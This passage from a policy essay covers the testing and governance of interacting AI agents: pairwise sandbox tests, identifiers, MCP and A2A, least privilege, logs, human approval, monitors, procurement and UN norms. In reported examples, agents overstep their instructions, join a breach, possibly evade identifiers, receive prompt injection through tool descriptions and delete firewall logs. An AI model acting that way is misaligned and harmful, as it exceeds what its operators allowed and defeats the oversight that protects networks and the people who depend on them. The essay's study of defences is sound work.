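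The host needs to run each agent alone on comparable tasks as well as in pairs, because a pair's pass rate doesn't separate failures caused by interaction from those that might have happened anyway. Suppose each of two agents oversteps its instructions in 1% of runs when it works alone. If working together made no difference, at least one of them would overstep in 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of joint runs. A rate of 6% would suggest that the agents were affecting each other. Runs with copies of the same agent would then help show whether it mattered that the agents came from different developers.

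The 2025 exercise identified its models only by letters. That was enough for its purpose of improving methods, but a ministry choosing an agent needs to know which pairs failed. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's aims and methods while withholding details that would help attackers. On that principle, governments and the developers concerned would receive results that name the models, and the public would receive the method and overall failure rates.

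Finally, the participants have to agree in advance on what happens when a test fails. A company testing its own model can fix the fault and retest before deciding on release. When a pair of agents fails, two developers are involved, and possibly neither agent is faulty, as with the two cars that keep to different sides of the road. Both developers should have to respond, either by changing their agents or by adopting a common convention, and operators should keep the two agents apart in sensitive settings until they pass a retest. A sandbox host cannot impose these requirements by itself, so they would have to come from a deployment standard or a contract.

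### The hosts SIPRI names

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes now has a narrower emphasis. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

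The Network has the strongest record of the three bodies in SIPRI's proposal. The 2025 exercise was its third, after those in November 2024 and February 2025. But it has been slow to address agents. Its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), does not cover tests of agents and refers evaluators to other guidance. The members intend to give agents particular attention in their next guides, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Better guidance on testing single agents would help, but it would not fill the gap SIPRI identified.

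China's absence is the Network's other serious weakness. Hosts can partly work around it because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. An institute can run those models without the developer's help. Singapore AISI estimates that models with published weights trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. An institute still couldn't test China's closed models this way, and it would have to guess at the tools and instructions that Chinese operators use. It also couldn't make the developer fix any problems it found.

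The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has members that own many of the agents a shared test would need. But it would not be neutral, because it would be judging its own members' products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that even outside evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an unequal balance of power with the companies they assess.

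The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a wider membership, which includes both China and the US. It also has long experience in technical standards and organises the AI for Good summits. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* urges international organisations to help states pool resources for testing AI, which would suit the ITU's role as a convener. However, SIPRI's essay cites no agent testing by either the ITU or the Forum, so its case for them rests on their membership. The Network's institutes could run the tests, with the Forum used to negotiate access to agents and the ITU to bring in states outside the Network.

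The existing tests that mix different developers' models are research games, such as Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Government sandboxes have been narrower, such as the one Singapore's government ran with Google. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes cooperation among several agents as still exploratory, and says common standards will matter more if agents from different organisations are to interact.

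### How many runs are enough?

Suppose ten developers each submit one agent, which gives 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. The host wants to be 95% confident that each pair fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

If a pair of agents fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% after about 2,995 runs, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three, *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a pair's failure rate is below 0.001, testers therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one run fails.

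| Combinations of ten agents | Number | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different agents | 45 | 135,000 |
| Each agent with a copy of itself | 10 | 30,000 |
| Groups of three different agents | 120 | 360,000 |

These totals cover one scenario, or one fixed mixture of scenarios, and give 95% confidence for each pair separately. A host that wanted 95% confidence about all 45 pairs at once would need about 6,800 clean runs per pair, or roughly 306,000 in total.

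By comparison, the cyber strand of the 2025 exercise ran each task ten times in its baseline tests. Ten runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Ten runs were enough for studying methods, but too few for a host to certify a pair of agents.

Marking the transcripts may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. In the 2025 exercise, the two models that served as judges disagreed with human markers about the safety of an agent's actions in about 23% and 28% of cases. A judge this unreliable cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because its errors would far outnumber the real failures. Human marking of 135,000 transcripts, at ten minutes each, would take 22,500 hours, or about a year's work for 13 people. Some failures, such as a message to a forbidden address, are easier to detect automatically, and hosts should design scenarios around these where they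 can.

The host could reduce the amount of testing by sampling scenarios instead of testing every pair to the same depth. It would list the situations in which agents are likely to meet, then draw a pair and a situation at random for each run. About 3,000 runs in total without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the average failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. But the average can be low even if one pair fails often. If all pairs were equally likely to meet, one could fail in 4.5% of its runs while the other 44 never failed, and the average would still be 1 in 1,000. A host should take this possibility seriously, given how much the choice of opponent mattered in Payne's games.

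A better plan is to test every pair lightly and then concentrate on the encounters that could do most harm. For example, testing each of the 45 pairs 100 times would take 4,500 runs and, if none failed, would rule out failure rates above about 3% for each pair. Another 3,000 runs for each of the five pairs most likely to meet in critical infrastructure would bring the total to 19,500, about a seventh of the full programme. France's institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper where they find a signal.

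This plan depends on knowing which encounters will be common or dangerous, which is partly guesswork before deployment. It is also unsuited to attackers, who will look for the one situation that makes an agent fail and use it repeatedly. To test for malicious exploitation, the host should pay skilled people to break the agents instead of estimating an average failure rate. Singapore AISI cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

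### What a clean result is worth

Even a large test covers only the conditions that the host thought to include. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same NPR report that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation.

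Singapore AISI notes that tests also tend to underestimate extreme risks, because a system may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. Tests of pairs cannot reveal behaviour that appears only in large groups of agents, and hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face breach. A few very large runs would reveal more about such behaviour than thousands of additional tests of pairs, although they could not establish that the failure rate is low.

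When one of the ten developers replaces its model, the results for nine pairs expire, and retesting them at the full standard takes 27,000 runs. If each developer released four new versions a year, retesting would take 1.08 million runs annually. Light tests of 100 runs per pair would reduce this to 36,000, and the host could save the longer tests for agents about to enter sensitive use. Each result should list the exact versions of both agents, including their tools, and expire when either developer makes a substantial change.

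## Setting standards for deploying agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives probably the most detailed official list of what a deployment standard for agents might contain. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence agency, wrote it with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

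The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that build or run their own agents. These organisations can decide who connects to their systems and what they record. But when an organisation's agent interacts with one from another company or state, the organisation controls only its own side of the interaction, and several of the requirements become much less useful.

### Agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and not just to the model. This matters because two copies of the same model can have different instructions, tools and owners. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record holds the identifier, the agent's name and type, the model and version, the human operator, and links to the agent's work. For security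 work, the record would also need to list the agent's permissions and a contact who can be reached at any hour.

Anyone can copy a label, so an agent has to prove that the label is its own, usually by signing messages with a secret key so that others can check the signature with the matching public key. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only inside one organisation's domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. States' agents would need global identifiers, and states would have to agree on who issues them. An issuer under one government's control could vouch for a false agent, so rival states would probably each want their own issuer.

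Identifiers mainly reduce malicious exploitation, by making impersonation harder. They also help when agents fail to coordinate, because they let one operator find the other. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that revealing multi-agent risks may require identifiers that other agents can see. If OpenAI had attached an identifier to its test agents' outgoing traffic, Hugging Face might have known within hours whose agents they were, unless the agents had found a way to bypass it.

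Attackers and intelligence services will not label their agents, though, so identifiers are most useful when lacking one has consequences, for instance when a bank or power company refuses unlabelled agents. A valid identifier does not show that an agent is behaving well, since someone who steals the agent's keys can act under its identity and benefit from its reputation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also raises the possibility that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

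Issuing identifiers is cheap, and the AICID prototype needs only lightweight web infrastructure. Keeping the records accurate and protecting users' privacy will probably cost more.

### Authenticated communication, MCP and A2A

Mutual authentication requires two agents to prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything. The joint guidance recommends it for every call from one agent to another, along with checks that an attacker has not altered a message or resent an old one. The technology is mature, and the main burden is managing the keys. Authentication offers no protection if an attacker has already tricked the agent at the other end, because the malicious message then arrives with a genuine signature. It also does not prevent two hostile agents from escalating a conflict over a secure connection.

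Authentication establishes who sent a message, but agents from different developers also need a common message format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A server lists and describes its tools, the model picks one, and the server runs it and returns the result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives updates until the work is done. Neither agent has to share its reasoning, memory or tools.

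Both protocols leave most decisions about how agents should behave to the agents' developers. MCP can carry a tool's description but cannot guarantee that it is truthful, and the joint guidance warns that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Tools can also send instructions back to the model, which attackers can use for prompt injection. A2A lets agents delegate tasks, but it does not specify how long a chain of delegation may become or what an agent should do if the other agent turns hostile. In the example of two cars on a narrow road, the protocols would let the cars communicate but would not determine which side each should take.

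Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, that December. Governments can influence both protocols mainly through the companies and engineers who help develop them. Changes will become harder to make as more services depend on the protocols.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues go further, proposing agent channels and commitment devices. Agent channels would separate agents' traffic from other traffic and could admit only agents with identifiers. Commitment devices would enforce promises between agents. In the earlier cyber example, escalating gave an agent a payoff of 4 instead of 3 against a restrained opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against one that escalated. Suppose each agent lodges a deposit *d* with a third party and loses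 it by escalating. The payoffs from escalating then fall to 4 − *d* and 1 − *d*, so restraint is the better choice in both cases if *d* is greater than 1.

Escrow services could hold such deposits for commercial agents, but two rival states would struggle to find a third party they both trusted to hold the deposits and decide who had escalated. Commitment devices are therefore more promising for markets than for cyber conflict.

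### Least-privilege access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task needs and removing them when the task ends. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To prevent this, the agencies recommend using credentials that expire when the task ends, checking every request anew, and keeping high-risk agents in separate zones.

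This is probably the most useful of the requirements, because it does not depend on predicting how agents will interact. An agent with no route to a power station's controls cannot damage them directly, whether through an attack, a misunderstanding or emergent behaviour.

Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, one agent might be able to read personnel files but not send messages outside the organisation, while another can send messages but not read the files. If the two can talk, the files can leak without either agent exceeding its permissions. Operators therefore need to review what connected agents can do as a group, and test whether agents they believe to be isolated really are. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian directorate gives similar advice for agents in cyber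 defence, including strict controls on interactions between systems. Tight permissions take effort to maintain and make agents less convenient, so staff will be tempted to loosen them.

### Activity logs

Logs let investigators reconstruct what agents did, though they rarely prevent harm by themselves. They are most useful for failed coordination and emergent behaviour, where investigators may not understand the problem until they have read the whole exchange. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering logs that trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the human authority that delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

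The joint guidance recommends keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents that the agents cannot alter, and requiring human approval before any records are deleted. It illustrates the need for this with another scenario, in which an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

When agents from two organisations interact, both organisations have a record of the messages, but each has a record of only its own agent's reasoning and internal actions. A standard could require synchronised clocks and a shared reference number for each exchange, so that investigators can match the two records. The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find. Logs may also contain secrets, which makes them expensive to protect and difficult to share.

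### Human approval

Under an approval rule, an agent prepares a consequential action but carries it out only after a person approves it. The joint guidance gives the examples of resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For high-stakes actions, they suggest requiring the agreement of several agents as well as a human.

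Requiring human approval can reduce the risk from conflicting goals by pausing an escalation. It fails when reviewers approve requests out of habit, or when each step in a harmful sequence looks harmless on its own. Approval also takes time, which can be a serious disadvantage in a conflict. For example, an attacker who needs no permission may succeed while a defender waits for an officer's permission to block the intrusion.

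For cyber defence, a reasonable compromise would be to base approval requirements on where an action takes effect. An agent could immediately block an address or disconnect one of its own side's machines, but would need approval for anything that affects someone else's network. This would preserve fast defence while slowing the actions most likely to provoke a response.

### Stopping and recalling agents

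An operator can order an agent to halt, but revoking its credentials is more reliable, because other services will then refuse its requests even if it keeps running. The joint guidance also recommends that agents stop and consult a human when uncertain, and that operators remain able to restore an earlier version known to behave well. Recalling an agent is a larger task, since a developer that discovers a dangerous fault has to reach everyone who runs the affected version. Identifiers that record the version would make this much easier.

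A reliable way to stop an agent limits the damage from any of SIPRI's four routes, if someone notices the problem in time. However, the agent may have created sub-agents or passed tasks to other companies' agents, and these keep running after it stops. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Stopping an agent abruptly can also do harm if other agents depend on it, so a standard should require a tested shutdown plan and a fallback, which add to the cost. Halting a hostile exchange from both sides would also require an agreement between adversaries.

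### Monitoring agents

Agents act too quickly for people to review everything they do. The joint guidance therefore recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run, and several independent monitoring systems that check the agents' reports against the logs. The "regulatory agents" in SIPRI's essay apply the same idea to risks that arise when agents interact. Monitors are the most direct technical response to emergent behaviour, because they can look for patterns across a whole group of agents.

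Monitors can fail even without the collusion that SIPRI warns about. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If they are copies of the same model, they will tend to miss the same actions, and the second monitor will add little. Operators should use monitors built on different developers' models.

Checking false alarms may be the largest running cost. Suppose agents exchange a million messages a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 330 hours, or a full day's work for about 42 people.

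Monitoring across organisations is further off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour. A monitor shared by two states would also need to read both sides' traffic, which their intelligence agencies would probably not allow.

A government that cannot count on others to cooperate should start with the requirements at the top of this table, which are useful even if no other government adopts them.

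| Requirement | Value if only one side adopts it | What it needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access | Keeps most of its value | Nothing |
| Means to stop or recall | Halts that side's agents | A matching halt |
| Monitoring agents | Covers that side's agents and incoming messages | Access to its agents |
| Activity logs | Show one side's reasoning and actions | Matching records |
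| Human approval | Slows one side of a spiral | Similar pauses |
| Authenticated communication | Lets that side refuse strangers | Compatible keys and protocols |
| Agent identifiers | Let that side refuse unlabelled agents | Identifiers that it can verify |

### What governments have published

The most detailed official texts on agents are voluntary. The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that its material is general, and the agencies accept no liability for its use. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, merely encourages organisations, including those in defence, to adopt the measures, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. The guidance's boldest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following it would avoid many of the dangers described in SIPRI's essay, but the agencies acknowledge that agents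 increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, calls for organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

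NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In early 2026, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, as reported in Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*. According to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*, comments on the project were due by 2 April, and responses to a separate request about agent security were due by 9 March. NIST also promised technical guidelines and reference architectures. Such guidelines are usually voluntary outside the US federal government.

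The EU AI Act is binding, but lawmakers did not write it with agents in mind. It regulates systems by their use, so an agent that helps run an electricity grid may count as high-risk while one that books travel does not. Developers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, cybersecurity, and a way for people to oversee and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

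Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing interaction risk. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. EU standard-setters could interpret this to include tests with other developers' agents, although the Act does not explicitly require them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

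On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments could improve oversight of each company's agents. Evaluators with access to both companies could also study how the two companies' agents interact, but the companies would have to agree to let the evaluators share what they learned.

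### From national rules to international ones

A national standard can spread through an international body such as the International Organization for Standardization or the Internet Engineering Task Force, where members negotiate a common text. NIST has made this easier by considering OAuth and OpenID Connect, two widely used login and authorisation protocols, instead of inventing its own. An international standard can also acquire legal weight, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate. But negotiations often take years, and large companies can send more engineers to them than small states can.

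Mutual recognition lets states keep their own testing bodies while accepting each other's results. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 states recognise one another's security certificates for IT products, up to a limited level of assurance. A similar arrangement for agents would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country, but it would depend on trust between the testing bodies. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Common Criteria arrangement, so a version for agents would probably begin among allies.

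Procurement can be faster because a government can decide what to buy without waiting for other states to agree. If a large buyer requires verifiable identifiers and standard logs, suppliers may find it cheaper to include them in every product than to maintain a separate version.

### Military and intelligence users

The agents that matter most to international security often fall outside civilian standards. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have reasons to avoid public registries and shared logs, which could reveal their operations. They may see compulsory pauses as a weakness an enemy could exploit.

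International law fills only part of this gap. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to assess whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* why this requirement works poorly for AI. Not every state has the obligation, the protocol does not define "new", and some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method at all. An agent that defends a military network could therefore escape review. Even a thorough review would focus on whether a state could use the agent lawfully, not on how it would interact with an opponent's agent.

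Goussac and Boulanin see procurement as a practical way to apply states' commitments on military AI. They argue that buyers should question whether they need AI for the task, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Buyers should also turn principles into explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids, because adding safeguards later is difficult. The contract then determines what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for failures.

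The report covers military AI in general, so buyers would need to add requirements for interaction between agents. A contract could set specific requirements instead of asking for a "controllable" agent: that it lose all access within ten seconds of a stop command, reject messages from unauthenticated agents, and undergo tests with named models from other developers. The contract should also cover updates, because some suppliers sell AI as a continuously updated service, and the agent in use a year later may differ from the one that passed the tests.

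Pressure to buy quickly could weaken these safeguards. Goussac and Boulanin note that the US defence department's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring and remedies. A year later, the department's Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Public documents do not explain how to reconcile that speed with careful review. The UK's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years but does not explain how the defence ministry's commitments on responsible AI apply.

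Ukraine has gone furthest in decentralising its military purchases. Units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, all of which reportedly must first pass a legal and ethical review. That review would be a sensible time to check agents, because checking them then would not delay each purchase.

Procurement works only if buyers know what to ask for and have enough bargaining power to get it. Goussac and Boulanin note that militaries face a shortage of skilled workers and hype that can obscure what products do. Arguello warns that states may become dependent on suppliers when they buy military AI. Arguello's brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, is based on remarks at UN talks in June 2026 and includes five governance questions to ask before signing a contract. Smaller states could strengthen their position by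 agreeing on common clauses and refusing to buy without them.

Military contracts are often secret, so even strict ones may do little to reassure a rival. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. A rival could then see what a state requires of its agents, but not whether the agents comply.

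## Agreeing norms among states

Strict contracts can restrain a government's own agents, but not the other agents they meet. To restrain those, a government needs promises from other governments. States have mostly made such promises about cyberspace and military AI through norms, because they have not managed to agree on treaties.

Norms among states bind officials and commanders, whereas norms built into agents govern how software treats other software. Suppose two governments promise not to disrupt each other's power grids. That promise does not settle how an agent guarding a grid should respond when another agent probes it. Two agents could also follow every rule of good conduct towards each other while one of them carries out an operation that its government had promised not to launch. An agreement on agents therefore needs both a promise between governments and a version of it that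 agents can follow. The promises states have written so far lack such a version.

### SIPRI's "social contract" for agents

SIPRI's essay argues that a "social contract" for agents could prevent many interaction problems, but it discusses the idea in a single paragraph and does not specify who would write or enforce the contract.

AI companies could write norms for agents fastest, since they already decide how their models treat users. But a company has no authority to decide when a state's agent may strike back at an intruder. Standards bodies could define the messages that agents need, such as one that means "stop, a human is checking this". They would be poorly suited to deciding what counts as a hostile act, which is a political question. Governments would have to settle such questions themselves, by agreeing on a few actions that no agent may take and on what an agent must do when it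 is unsure. Engineers could then turn the agreement into specifications and tests.

States also need a way to make the agent follow the contract. An operator can put it in the agent's instructions, which is easy and can work, as it did in Elbaum and Panter's experiment. But the operator can delete the instruction just as easily, and a malicious message may lead the agent to disregard it. A developer can train the norm into the model, which is harder to undo, although a government that holds the model's weights could retrain it. The most dependable method is to block forbidden actions from outside the model, through permissions and filters. Filters can enforce a rule such as "send nothing to these addresses" but not one such as "respond proportionately", so states should prefer norms that a machine can check, even if these cover less.

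Groups of agents may also drift from the norms that people give them. In the naming experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, a committed minority of agents could switch a whole group to a different name. A state that wanted to undermine a social contract might therefore not need to control most of the agents, though a naming game is very different from a cyber operation.

The essay does not discuss what happens when one side's agents ignore the contract. An agent that always follows the contract is easy to exploit, as the cooperative models were in Payne's tournament. The usual solution is conditional restraint, in which each side holds back until it catches the other escalating and then escalates permanently.

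Let δ be the probability, after each round, that the two sides will meet again, and let *q* be the probability that the victim notices a violation and traces it to the right state. With the payoffs from the earlier cyber example, permanent restraint is worth 3 per round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 per round until its opponent catches it, and 1 per round after that. Comparing the two totals, restraint pays at least as well as cheating when

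δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

If victims catch every violation, states benefit from restraint as long as the chance of meeting again is at least one in three. That minimum rises to 83% if victims catch only one violation in ten. Rival states meet constantly in cyberspace, so they could satisfy even the higher minimum, but only if they care about the long run, and a government that expects a war next month may not.

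Conditional restraint is dangerous if agents apply it by themselves, because a single mistaken accusation could start a permanent conflict. A social contract should let an agent protect its own network and stop communicating with an agent that breaks the rules, but should leave retaliation to people.

### The UN's cyber norms

The UN's eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace come closer than any other existing text to covering interacting agents. A UN group of government experts wrote them in 2015, and later that year the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. They are voluntary, but China, Russia and the United States all accepted them. They cover a state's conduct whatever technology it uses, so they still apply when a state uses an AI agent instead of a human hacker.

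Several of these norms would apply directly. States should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. They should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. After an incident, they should consider all the relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of attribution. This last norm is useful when agents are involved because it discourages a government from assuming that another government ordered an agent's actions.

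The words "knowingly" and "intentionally" create the loophole. If an agent damages a power station that nobody told it to touch, its government can truthfully say that it did not intend the damage. This claim is more plausible when agents interact, because the damage may result from a series of responses that neither government chose. The norm on territory has a similar weakness, because a government is unlikely to know that agents took part in an attack if their developer does not. OpenAI, for example, was slow to recognise its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

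States could narrow this gap without writing a twelfth norm by agreeing that a government acts knowingly if it deploys an agent after tests have shown that the agent regularly exceeds its instructions, or if it keeps the agent running after another state has reported harm. The permanent UN forum on cybersecurity that states agreed to create in July 2025 would be the natural place to agree on this. Such an agreement would not settle the separate and harder question of legal responsibility for what an agent does.

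### Texts on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, states should give each military AI system explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously within those uses, and be able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. These measures would cover a military cyber agent, but they apply to each system separately, so a state could honour them without ever testing its agent against another live agent. The endorsing states could fix this by agreeing that rigorous testing includes encounters with the kinds of agent their forces expect to meet.

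The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which the United States endorsed and China did not. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to SIPRI, Boulanin explored on its agentic AI panel whether agents pose fundamentally new challenges for peace and security or only familiar ones. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. REAIM is a good place to develop wording on interacting agents, but at present it is poorly suited to obtaining promises from the states most likely to deploy them.

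The General Assembly has more members but has gone less far. Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, asked the UN secretary-general to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 states replied, whereas 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. States listed cyber defence among AI's opportunities and unintended escalation among its risks, although SIPRI's cyber scenario shows how cyber defence could lead to escalation. They also named eleven priorities for future talks, including confidence-building measures and AI that supports combat, but not the effects of agents on one another.

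The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Companies and researchers could take part alongside all UN members, which suits a technical subject that few diplomats know well. But participants were only to share their views on Guterres's report, not to agree a norm.

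### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any state can block a decision. Support has grown for banning those that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and restricting the rest. By 2025, most states in its expert group had endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They disagreed about whether the law already requires such control, as Austria and Pakistan argue, or it is only good guidance, as the United States argues.

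How far a future instrument covers interacting agents will depend largely on its definition of these weapons. Bruun and colleagues describe a dispute over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep it, but most states want to remove it because it might exclude weapons that injure people or damage objects. The group has explored a compromise that would keep the word but clarify that a weapon need not kill to be covered.

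Another dispute could matter more for groups of agents. Some states, including India, Japan and Singapore, want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states consider identification part of selection. Under the stricter wording, a state could have one agent identify targets, a second select them and a third fire, and then claim that none of the three meets the definition. The instrument could prevent this by treating connected agents as a single system.

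Even a broad definition would probably exclude most cyber agents, because the talks are about weapons that apply force to targets. The group's draft, known as the rolling text, has sections on the definition, humanitarian law, prohibitions, compliance and accountability. No section specifically addresses what happens when two sides' autonomous weapons meet.

The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons received 166 votes in favour, according to a United Nations press release. Its 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 80/57), received 164 votes in favour and 6 against, with 7 abstentions. The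 United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the 2025 one, and China abstained in 2025.

In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. It describes the vote as one by the UN General Assembly, but News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as placing it in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its texts to the full Assembly. The result should therefore be compared with the 156 votes that the previous resolution received in committee (Stop Killer Robots, 2025),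 which means support rose by seven. A comparison with the 164 votes that resolution received in the full Assembly would suggest a small fall.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had wanted rapid adoption of a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one.

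For interacting agents, agreeing the definition is more urgent than agreeing the legal form. States that want the definition to cover groups of connected agents have until 2028 to include them in the text, and adding them afterwards will be much harder.

### The civilian track

The UN handles civilian AI separately, through its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both have mandates only for non-military uses.

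In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting both bodies. Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying the Russian agency TASS, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) both give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade resolution approved at the same meeting, so it may have repeated one figure by mistake. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

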